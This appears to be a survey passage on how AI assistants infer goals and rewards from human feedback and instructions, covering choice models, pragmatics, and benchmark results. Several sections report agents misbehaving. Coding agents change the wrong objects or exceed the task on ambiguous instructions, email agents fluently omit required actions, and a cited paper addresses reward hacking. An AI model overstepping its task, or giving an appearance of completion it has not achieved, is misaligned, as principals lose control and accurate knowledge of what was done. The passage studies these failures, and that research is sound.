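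A savings instruction can have the same kind of gap. Suppose the principal wrote "get me the highest interest" while comparing insured bank accounts, and the assistant later finds an uninsured scheme that pays twice as much. Following the instruction led to good choices among insured accounts whether or not the principal minds risk, so the instruction is weak evidence that they would accept the scheme.

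Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave reward functions that another environment would rule out. This happens when the possible courses of action in the first environment never differ in some way that matters in the second. They address this by choosing environments that complement each other before choosing which questions to ask. In gridworlds, a reward function learned this way led to no loss in environments the learner had never seen, a result that spreading the same number of queries at random did not achieve. The teacher in these experiments was simulated and made no mistakes.

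Later work addresses the same problem as *Inverse Reward Design* by other means. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains a system against a set of plausible written rewards, namely those sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

Every kind of feedback has the same form in the model, so an assistant can combine a sentence, a correction and a press of the off switch by multiplying their probabilities under each candidate reward function. This assumes that, once the reward function is fixed, one piece of feedback gives no information about the next. Each kind of feedback can have its own β.

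The kinds of feedback complement each other. A demonstration shows that one course of action beats all the alternatives from the same starting point, so it is very informative when feedback is scarce, but it doesn't rank the alternatives. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most with five queries of each type, but that comparisons did so with unlimited queries, because they can rank any two courses of action. Jeon and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they let a simulated robot pick the most useful kind of query at each step. Demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

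Recent systems still learn one reward function from all types of feedback, but they don't always use the same formula for each type. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, each with its own probability model. For stops, it replaces the choice between two options with a probability of intervening that grows as the robot's mistakes add up, which seems closer to how a supervisor loses patience.

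Using only simulated feedback, Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner is wrong about how noisy the feedback is. In two gridworlds, the combined system kept at least 90% of its performance when the error was about comparisons, ratings or stops, but performance fell to between 38% and 50% when the error was about demonstrations. So extra kinds of feedback can compensate for a wrong assumption about one of them, but not if the system relies heavily on that one.

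### The choice of how to give feedback

Multiplying the probabilities leaves out one piece of evidence. Someone who can either push a robot onto a better path or switch it off has to pick one. Jeon and colleagues call this *meta-choice* and model it with the same exponential rule, applied in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, with choice set Cᵢ, and then picks an option within it:

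$$P(c^*\mid r)=P(C_i\mid r)\;P(c^*\mid r,C_i),$$

$$P(C_i\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi_0(C_i)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi_0(C_j)}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

The grounding ψ₀(Cᵢ) is the distribution of behaviour the person would bring about by using that kind of feedback, including their own mistakes in using it. A separate parameter, β₀, measures how well people pick the kind. (If the same option could belong to several kinds, the assistant adds up the products.)

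Jeon and colleagues tried this in a gridworld where a robot heads for a goal and should avoid lava. A simulated person can correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction leads through lava, so a person who minds lava switches the robot off. A robot that knows corrections were available can be more confident that lava is bad than one that considers only the off switch, because it can infer that the person gave up on the goal to keep it out of the lava. In another layout, the best choice is to correct the path. The person could have switched the robot off but didn't, which is evidence that they want it to reach the goal.

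In both layouts, the robot that used meta-choice ruled out more reward functions and made better decisions in environments it hadn't seen. Its advantage grew as β₀ rose. At β₀ = 0, when the person picked the kind of feedback at random, the two robots did equally well.

That comparison gave the robot the true value of β₀, which a real assistant wouldn't have. Jeon and colleagues repeated the experiment with robots that assumed values from 0 to 10, whatever the true value was. When the person chose between kinds of feedback with at least moderate care (β₀ of 2.5 or above), a wrong estimate changed the robot's beliefs only slightly. But when the person chose at random and the robot assumed otherwise, its beliefs were badly wrong and its expected losses were high. They conclude that an assistant should ignore meta-choice if it detects that a person is bad at choosing the right kind of feedback.

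People also pick a kind of feedback for reasons unrelated to the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research in which people usually preferred re-ranking a robot's options when there were many possible actions, and making small improvements to its path when the task was complex. Jeon and colleagues note that effort matters too, since a heavy robot is hard to push, and suggest including it in the model. It is harder to account for people not knowing their options. Somebody who closes the savings app because they can't find the settings hasn't rejected the option of changing them. The same caution applies when a person hands over a decision instead of making it.

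### What the model leaves to the designer

Someone has to specify the choice set and the grounding before the assistant can infer anything. An explicit choice set is easy to record, but specifying an implicit one means guessing which options the principal considered or could have considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot's belief moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

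The robot's inference also depends on how many paraphrases of each instruction the designer lists. Suppose the designer of the rug robot lists ten paraphrases of "avoid the rug" but only one of "go straight". With β = 1, a principal who doesn't care about the rug now uses one of these paraphrases 79% of the time, up from 27% when there was only one. Hearing any of them raises the robot's belief that the rug matters to just 56%, instead of 77%. This happens because the exponential rule counts each paraphrase as a separate alternative, and Pitis identifies redundant options as a case where the rule's central axiom fails. Listing behaviours instead of sentences would fix this example, but it would also discard any information in the principal's choice between two similar sentences.

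For demonstrations, the choice set is supposed to contain every course of action the person could have shown. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each demonstration with random behaviour, because this worked better in experiments than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. This is a reasonable engineering decision, but it means the choice set no longer describes what the person considered.

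The grounding matters just as much for "From now on, you decide about my savings". In the earlier calculation, the designer grounded the sentence to a complete takeover, which was worth 0 to someone who wants help only with the deposit. Suppose the designer instead grounds it to a takeover in which the principal can reverse every decision, and this is worth 0.8 to that person. They then have less reason to avoid the broad sentence, so hearing it is weaker evidence of a wish for a full transfer. With β = 1 and the same prior of 20%, the probability of that wish is now 29% instead of 40%. Yet the best action is now the reversible takeover, with an expected score of 0.86 against 0.71 for deciding only about the deposit. The assistant does more for the principal while being less sure that they want a full transfer, only because the designer interpreted "decide" differently.

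The designer also has to choose or estimate β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β can badly damage learning, and that fitting it to data for each kind of feedback helps. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for each judgement. In the usual method of training language models from human feedback, people choose between two answers and a reward model learns from their choices through the exponential formula. Here, a language model also estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected each choice, and the more likely this is, the further the method lowers β. Even when three out of four training labels favoured the biased answer, the resulting model picked the unbiased answer more often than a model trained without the adjustment.

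Horter and colleagues' method can only discount a suspect judgement by lowering β, which still treats the error as random. But a bias pushes people in a particular direction, and a model of that direction could recover some of what they meant.

Because β always multiplies the reward, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't separate how much people care from how carefully they choose. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why this matters when β varies from one feature to another. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't mind where the cup goes or was too busy keeping it upright to think about the laptop.

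Their robot uses the variation to detect which features the person may have neglected. It then explains that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that account for it. In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. Similarly, if a principal's past savings accounts had very different withdrawal terms, an assistant managing their savings could ask whether quick access matters before concluding that the principal is indifferent to it.

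## Pragmatic models of instruction following

The choice model treats a sentence much like a shove or a press of the off switch. But a sentence has a conventional meaning, and people routinely mean more than that or something else. *Pragmatics*, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning in context, has an account of how listeners work out what the speaker means, and researchers have built instruction-following systems on it.

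### Grice's cooperative speaker

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on a *cooperative principle*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the assumption that the people we talk to are trying to communicate sensibly. If a remark would be pointless when taken literally, listeners who keep to that assumption look for something the speaker could sensibly have meant. Grice called this implied meaning a *conversational implicature*.

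Some implicatures come with a particular word. The "some" in "Some boys play" normally suggests that not all of them do. Other implicatures depend on the situation. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", which means no here, although those words don't normally mean no.

"Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about ability. The speaker can already see that the hearer is able to pass it, so the hearer infers that the speaker wants the salt and passes it instead of answering "yes". The inference can fail when a physiotherapist asks the same question of someone recovering from wrist surgery, because the physiotherapist may really want to know about the wrist. Hints need even more context. A principal who says "I never know what to do with this deposit" may be asking for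 help or just complaining.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some boys play; in fact, all of them do." A speaker can't cancel the conventional meaning this way, because "Some boys play; in fact, none do" is a contradiction. An assistant should therefore be readier to give up an implicature than the conventional meaning, especially with a speaker it doesn't know.

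### The rational speech act model

The *rational speech act* model expresses Grice's reasoning mathematically. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes the model as having three parts: a literal listener, a pragmatic speaker who anticipates that listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker.

Suppose the principal tells the assistant, "Some of my accounts are insured." Either all the accounts are insured or only some are, and the assistant at first considers the two equally likely. The principal could have said "all" instead of "some".

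The *literal listener* uses only the conventional meaning. It rules out any state of the world *w* in which the sentence *u* is false and otherwise keeps its prior:

$$L_0(w\mid u)\ \propto\ T(u,w)\,P(w),$$

where *T(u, w)* is 1 if the sentence is true in that state and 0 if it is false. "All" makes this listener certain that every account is insured. "Some" is true in both states, because if all the accounts are insured then some of them are, so the literal listener stays at 50%.

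The *speaker* follows the exponential choice rule. The reward for a sentence is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would then assign to the truth, minus the cost *c(u)* of saying it:

$$S_1(u\mid w)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,[\log L_0(w\mid u)-c(u)]\big).$$

If only some accounts are insured, "all" is false and the speaker always says "some". If every account is insured, both sentences are true, but "all" makes the literal listener twice as confident that every account is insured as "some" does. With β = 1 and equal costs, this speaker then says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third.

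The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker, *L*₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ *S*₁(*u* | *w*) *P*(*w*). On hearing "some", it computes

$$L_1(\text{not all}\mid\text{"some"})=\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times\tfrac13}=0.75.$$

With β = 3 the figure is 90%. The listener inferred from the principal's failure to say "all" that some accounts are probably uninsured. The calculation did not change the meaning of "some".

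This works only if the principal knows the facts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they have checked just one account and would say "some" whether or not all the accounts are insured. Then the probability that not all the accounts are insured falls from 75% to 60%. An assistant that ignores this possibility would be too confident that not all of them are insured.

In this version the speaker wants only to inform. But someone who asks for the salt cares about what the listener does, so for requests the reward has to include the value of the listener's action.

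### Stopping at the right place on a route

Early applications mostly used games in which a listener picked one object from a handful. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) extended the idea to long sequences of actions. In one of its virtual environments, a listener had to follow human-written directions through a grid of hallways with patterned floors and a few pieces of furniture.

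They trained a base listener to turn directions into actions and a base speaker to describe actions in words. Both were neural networks that learned from human examples. Since scoring every possible route would take too long, the base listener proposes a shortlist. The speaker model then estimates how likely someone would be to describe each route with the words *d*, and the system chooses the action sequence

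$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\ P_{S_0}(d\mid a)^{\lambda}\;P_{L_0}(a\mid d)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The weight λ, which Fried and colleagues tuned on separate data, sets how much the speaker's probability counts against the listener's own.

In one example, the direction is "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". The base listener passes two objects but walks too far and ends at a sofa. The pragmatic listener stops earlier. Someone who wanted the listener to reach the sofa would probably have said "go to the sofa", so the speaker model assigns this description a low probability given the longer route.

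Reasoning about the speaker raised accuracy in the hallways by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points for single sentences and by 9.3 to 11.0 points for whole routes, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. In three other tasks, which involved manipulating objects such as coloured beakers, the gains were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points. To check whether the improvement came only from combining more networks, Fried and colleagues compared ten listeners and ten speakers together with twenty listeners. The mixed group was more accurate on single sentences in the hallways, at 71.6% compared with 68.5%.

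The benefit was much larger when the system wrote the instructions and anticipated how a listener would interpret them. People then followed them correctly 12 to 46 points more often. The base listener may have had less to gain because it had already picked up some pragmatic habits from directions that people had written for other people.

### Words and actions as joint evidence

People rarely give instructions while standing still, and what they are doing often settles what they mean. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that uses both. It assumes that the principal has a goal *g*, makes a plan π for the two of them, carries out their own part and mentions some of the assistant's part aloud. Write *s* for the state of the world, *a* for the principal's action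 and *u* for their words at each step *t*. Leaving out some details, the assistant's belief is

$$P(g,\pi\mid a_{1:T},u_{1:T})\ \propto\ P(g,\pi)\prod_{t}P(a_t\mid s_t,\pi)\,P(u_t\mid s_t,\pi).$$

CLIPS estimates the probability of the principal's words by picking out the important steps in each candidate plan, such as handing over a key, and forming short commands from them. A language model then scores how naturally the words express each command. "Can you pass me the red key?" fits every plan that involves a red key. If there are three red keys, the direction in which the principal is walking can show which plan the principal is following.

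The formula includes the principal's actions but deliberately leaves out the assistant's own. If it included them, an assistant that had not moved yet would treat its own inaction as part of the plan and conclude that the principal had a goal requiring no help. After each update, the assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the remaining goals.

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a gridworld where the principal wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated home. They compared it with versions that used only words or only actions, and with literal listeners, which inferred a command from the words without considering the principal's goal. The "efficient" literal listener carried out the command with the least effort, while the "naive" one picked any object that fitted the description. This table gives the gridworld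 results. Precision is the share of an assistant's chosen actions that were among the best for helping the principal, and recall is the share of those best actions that it chose.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
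| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The alternatives' plans were 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as those of CLIPS. In the simulated home, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for inference from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In one household problem, the principal puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but an assistant can infer it from the plates.

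These problems favour CLIPS to some extent, because the researchers wrote them to need context and the simulated principal followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. GPT-4V is also several generations old. The comparison with people is more independent evidence. Average judgements across 100 participants correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023) had found a similar correlation of 0.96 in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, where people watched a human and a robot and guessed their shared goal.

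CLIPS can choose help that is useful under several goals. When the principal asks it to unlock "the red door" and there are two red doors, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the likely gems. But it cannot ask which door the principal meant. It also considers every possible goal separately, which works for four gems but not for all the goals a person might have for their savings.

### Language models as listeners

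Today's assistants usually have no separate speaker model. They learn from text in which people leave much unsaid, and researchers test how much pragmatics the assistants have learned.

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) reports that most models, except Claude 3 Opus, understood indirect speech significantly worse than direct speech. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky (2025) examined whether models' outputs depended on what users wanted or on how they phrased it. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually followed intent more closely, but the gains were often modest.

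The best models now do very well on short examples. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the right interpretation of indirect remarks 96.7% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 95.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 93.3%. The average across all eight was 86.7%. More than 84% of the models' errors on indirect remarks came from taking the words literally.

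Cao and colleagues also used longer dialogues from television comedies to test whether models understand humour, irony and remarks that break the usual rules of conversation. Every model did worse on these than on short, purpose-written items. Gemini still scored above the average of ten native speakers on all three English tasks. But the tests were multiple-choice, which makes them easier because the intended meaning is among the options.

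More reasoning time doesn't always help. Kou and colleagues found that thinking longer before answering made 30 of 40 open models take "some" or "or" more literally. In GPT-5, high reasoning effort reduced the "not all" reading of "some" by 20.6 percentage points compared with minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 changed in the opposite direction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave conflicting results depending on the question format.

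To see when the interpretation changed, Kou and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning and forced an answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose "not all" 36% of the time before reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (word fragments) and 1% at the end. They conclude that models use the extra reasoning to work out what strictly follows from the sentence. It also often improved models' understanding of indirect answers like the one about gloves. A literal reading of "some" is logical, but it could lead an assistant to leave money in an account because "Some of my accounts are insured" doesn't rule out that this one is insured.

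### Unclear references

A pragmatic listener can choose between interpretations only if the speaker would have described them differently. If a principal has two old accounts and says "close the old one", reasoning about the speaker may not help, because the words fit both equally well. The assistant then has to look for more evidence or ask.

Coding agents often guess what an ambiguous instruction refers to. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 2,208 instructions for maintaining software systems. Some instructions named the exact object to change, while others used phrases such as "the stale config" that could refer to several objects. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. These rates are for agents running with user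 confirmation of each action switched off.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by removing one part of the instructions at a time or making it ambiguous. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Success fell to 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files, no runs succeeded, although the agents finished the work as often as before.

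That zero is weak evidence about pragmatic skill, since the scoring enforced restrictions that the request no longer mentioned. The agents' questions also went unanswered, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask could still fail. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised the success rate when goals were missing from 12.5% to 36.6%. But with three of the four *harnesses* (the programs that connect a model to its tools), agents asked questions in only about a tenth of the runs with incomplete instructions.

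A test of unstated restrictions is fairer if the agent can discover them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the agent can find the relevant constraints, including privacy limits and risks of serious damage, by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

### Different speakers

The same words can call for different inferences depending on who says them. For example, when a couple shares a savings account, one partner may always say "all" when they mean all, while the other often says "some" out of habit. An assistant that uses a single speaker model for both will infer too much from one partner's "some" or too little from the other's.

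*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tests whether models adjust to the speaker in a block-building game. Two speakers sometimes leave out the colour or number of blocks. Pia does so only when the builder can safely copy the previous structure. With Lisa, copying gives the right answer in only 4 of 12 such cases. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5.

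With Pia, copying earns 10 points and asking first earns 5. With Lisa, copying loses 3.3 points on average, while asking still earns 5. So once builders know the speakers, they should ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia. None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12.00, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 8.50 and 9.50, respectively. Both were more accurate, at 85.6% and 89.4%, but gave up many points by asking Pia questions that her habits made unnecessary.

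When Bila and colleagues had the three models rate their confidence rather than ask questions, all three gave lower ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions, though Claude's were only slightly lower. The models had therefore detected a difference. Newer models have since replaced these three, but tests that only ask for an interpretation can easily miss the gap between detecting a difference and acting on it.

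### Polite and vague wording

The cost term in the speaker formula usually stands for effort. It can also stand for embarrassment, but then the listener has to know how embarrassing this speaker finds a direct request. Suppose an assistant expects people who badly want help to hint rather than ask 10% of the time, and people who only half want it to hint 60% of the time. If the assistant starts out 50% confident that the person badly wants help, a hint lowers its confidence to 14%. But a very polite principal might hint 60% of the time in either case, and then its confidence should stay at 50%.

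Vague words cause problems at an earlier stage, the literal listener. "Keep my money fairly safe" has no agreed cut-off, so a designer has to decide which investments count before the assistant can reason further. Two designers could reasonably choose different cut-offs, and their assistants would buy different investments for the same person.

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) measured how phrasing affects email assistants. They used a language model to rewrite requests either indirectly, as hints, or in formal language, and kept only versions that still asked for the same thing. With GPT-5.6 Terra, indirect requests reduced accuracy in answering questions about old emails by 3.2 percentage points, success in a test of conversations that required tools by 22.4 points, and success in a test of workplace email tasks by 10.7 points. Formal wording made no significant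 difference to the question answering but reduced success in the other two tests by 13.9 and 12.2 points. Real users may hint differently from a language model, so the exact losses could differ in practice.

The agents mostly failed by doing too little. In the conversations, they left out more of the required actions but didn't take significantly more wrong ones. In the workplace tasks, formal wording raised the share of runs in which the agent used no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can reply fluently and still omit a step. A principal who asks politely for help with a maturing deposit might get a pleasant answer and find out later that the agent never moved the money.

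## Whether an instruction covers one action or a standing goal

Suppose a deposit matures and the principal says, "Put it in the easy-access account." The assistant knows what to do with this deposit, but not with the next one. The principal may always want quick access to their money, or they may just need cash this month for a new boiler. An assistant that generalises too little will ask the same question every time a deposit matures, while one that generalises too much could leave the savings in a low-interest account for years when the principal needed the cash only once.

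*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) connects this problem to how closely the speaker expects to supervise the listener. A speaker who won't be there for the listener's next choice has a reason to explain what makes an action good instead of just naming one.

### Instructions, descriptions and the horizon

In their setting, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. There are nine kinds, each with a colour and a texture. Green is worth 2 points, blue −2, spots 1, stripes −1, and red and solid 0, so a spotted green mushroom is worth 3. The tourist comes to a patch with three different kinds and takes one. Only the guide knows what each feature is worth.

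The guide can say one sentence, either an *instruction* or a *description*. An instruction names a kind of mushroom, as in "Take the spotted red one," and a description gives the value of one feature, as in "Green is worth 2." A literal listener who hears an instruction takes that kind whenever it is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the listener knows only that feature's value and usually picks the mushroom that looks best.

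The *horizon*, H, is the number of choices the speaker expects the listener to make on the strength of that sentence. At a horizon of 1, the guide can see the only patch the tourist will visit. At a horizon of 4, the tourist goes on alone to three more patches that the guide can't see. For a guide with reward function r who is looking at patch s, the value of saying u is

$$U(u\mid r,s,H)=\frac1H\,U_{\text{present}}(u\mid r,s)+\Big(1-\frac1H\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u\mid r).$$

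The present term is the reward a literal listener would earn in this patch, and the future term is that reward averaged over all 84 possible patches. The guide then chooses between sentences by the usual exponential rule.

Suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). A tourist told "Take the spotted red one" earns 1 point here, but averages only 0.25 in later patches, because spotted red mushrooms appear in a third of them and the tourist has to guess in the rest. A tourist told "Green is worth 2" picks at random here, because no mushroom is green, and averages −0.67, but earns about 1.28 per patch later. With these figures, the formula gives the following values.

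| Horizon | "Take the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.08 |

A guide choosing between only these two sentences should switch to the description at a horizon of 3. Even the best possible instruction, "Take the spotted green one", averages only 0.75 in later patches, because two thirds of those patches contain no spotted green mushroom.

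Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a nearly perfect guide with a full set of sentences. In one patch, the guide recommended the spotted red mushroom at short horizons. It warned against blue at longer horizons and recommended green at the longest, although the patch contained nothing green. At a horizon of 1, descriptions did almost as well as instructions, because one feature often singles out the best of only three mushrooms. Instructions had a larger advantage at short horizons when there were more mushrooms.

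### Inferring the horizon and the reward together

A pragmatic listener infers different things about the reward function depending on the horizon, which here is the number of patches the guide had in mind. If the guide was thinking only of this patch, "Take the spotted red one" shows that spotted red is probably better than the other two mushrooms here. If the guide was thinking of ten patches, the same instruction suggests that spotted red is worth taking almost anywhere.

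The listener usually doesn't know which of these the guide had in mind. Sumers and colleagues therefore have it consider every combination of reward function and horizon, and then add up over the horizons:

$$P(r\mid u,s)\ \propto\ \sum_H P(u\mid r,s,H)\,P(H)\,P(r).$$

Whether the guide gives an instruction or a description is evidence about the horizon. Suppose the listener already knows what the features are worth and thinks the horizon is equally likely to be 1 or 4. With β = 3 and the two sentences from the table, a guide with a horizon of 1 gives the instruction 99% of the time, and a guide with a horizon of 4 gives it 26% of the time. The listener is therefore 79% sure that the horizon is 1 after hearing the instruction, and 99% sure that it is 4 after hearing the description.

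A listener who also has to learn the values will apply an instruction mainly to the current case and a description much more widely. So "Put it in the easy-access account" should only modestly affect what the assistant does with next year's deposit, while "I always want to be able to get at my money" should affect it a lot.

### What people told the tourists

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 utterances in total. Participants could see one patch, and an itinerary told them whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more that they couldn't see. They chose from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never learned what the tourists did with the advice.

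Participants preferred instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The preference shifted much more between one patch and two than between two and four, though both changes were statistically significant. Nearly all participants used both instructions and descriptions.

The researchers then gave these utterances to several simulated listeners. Future reward is a listener's average score over all possible patches after hearing one utterance. A listener who knew every value would score 1.75. Regret applies to a learner that also sees what its own picks are worth. It is the number of points the learner loses over 25 choices compared with always taking the best mushroom available, so lower is better.

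| Listener | Future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the horizon gave a slightly higher future reward than knowing it, which is possible because people didn't follow the model exactly. On regret, knowing the horizon was slightly better. Both differences are small. Guessing a fixed horizon cost more, especially when the listener assumed that every sentence was only about the present patch. (Assuming a long horizon has its own danger, since the speaker may not be trying to teach anything general.)

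The overall gain in future reward came entirely from instructions. Compared with the literal listener, the one that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more per patch after the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less after the 1,569 descriptions. The loss arose because this listener assumes that the guide cares only about what the tourist picks and will exaggerate if that helps. When told "Spots are worth 1", it therefore suspects that they might be worth 2. Real participants almost always gave the true value, even when an exaggeration would have steered the tourist better. By these figures, a listener that took descriptions at face value and reasoned only about instructions would have scored about 0.97, higher than any in the table. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, has since proposed a speaker who cares about the listener's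 beliefs as well as their actions.

The regret results also show that following instructions helped the literal learner early on but held it back later. About 57% of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom. "Take the solid green one" can be good advice for the patch in view, but the literal learner kept taking solid green mushrooms even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were better.

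The experiment made the problem easier than it usually is, because the menus clearly separated instructions from descriptions and participants could look up exactly what every feature was worth. Outside the experiment, few people could put a number on how much they value quick access to their savings.

### When one sentence does both jobs

In ordinary speech, the same words can pick out an action and reveal a preference. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The customer mentioned the airline rather than the price, so the airline is probably what matters to them, and they may still prefer a cheaper flight if everything else is equal. Someone who looked only at the choice might instead conclude that the customer likes expensive flights.

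The model treats the sentence as a mixture. Here M is the set of flights on offer:

$$P(u\mid r,M)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid r,M)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid r).$$

The first part is the probability that a speaker trying to get the right flight now would choose these words, and the second is the probability that a speaker describing what they like in general would choose them. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". It is similar to a short horizon, but they fixed it at 0.5 instead of inferring it from each sentence.

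Pairs of online workers produced 2,568 utterances while booking flights. One worker had preferences about eight features, such as price and airline, and told the other which of three flights to book. The pair earned more if the second worker could soon book correctly without help, so the first had a reason to be informative. Some still wrote things like "i like the flight that is $64", which is almost useless for the next booking.

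Lin and colleagues tested their model on new sets of three flights, where random choice would be right 33% of the time. The model chose the best flight 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that learned only from which flight the person meant and 57.8% for one that learned only from the wording as a description. The test used the 91 games in which the human pairs had communicated best, so accuracy would probably be lower with ordinary users.

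Wording helped most at the start, but after several rounds the chosen flights became more useful, because people kept mentioning the same few features while each new choice gave some information about every feature. An assistant with a record of years of savings decisions could therefore learn preferences that the principal never thought to mention.

When someone says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", the model still couldn't distinguish a preference for JetBlue from a way of identifying the flight. Picking the more accurate of the two simpler versions in every round would have raised accuracy to 62.9%, but that requires knowing the answer in advance. "I'll take the five-year bond" has the same ambiguity. The principal may like long commitments, or the bond may have been the only five-year product on the list.

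### How far current assistants carry a preference

Assistants that remember what users tell them often apply a preference too widely. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of situations with the same stored preference and request, where the preference should guide the answer in only one. When the models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71–92% of the scored pairs and handled both situations well in only 4–18%. The scoring excluded hedged answers. In one case, the user drank only hand-poured coffee but had just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

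*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in formal letters. Ten somewhat older models applied unsuitable preferences, such as for jokes and emojis, in letters to banks and tax officials in 38–86% of cases. Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut the rate from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of treating a lasting correction as if it were over. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *TellOnce* that coding agents with a memory tool still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences from users' earlier corrections. Their system turns each correction into a rule with a stated scope and exceptions. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, and it leaves a rule inactive if the scope is unclear. On one benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol, its violation rate was 39.2%, compared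 with 81.5% for the strongest competing memory system.

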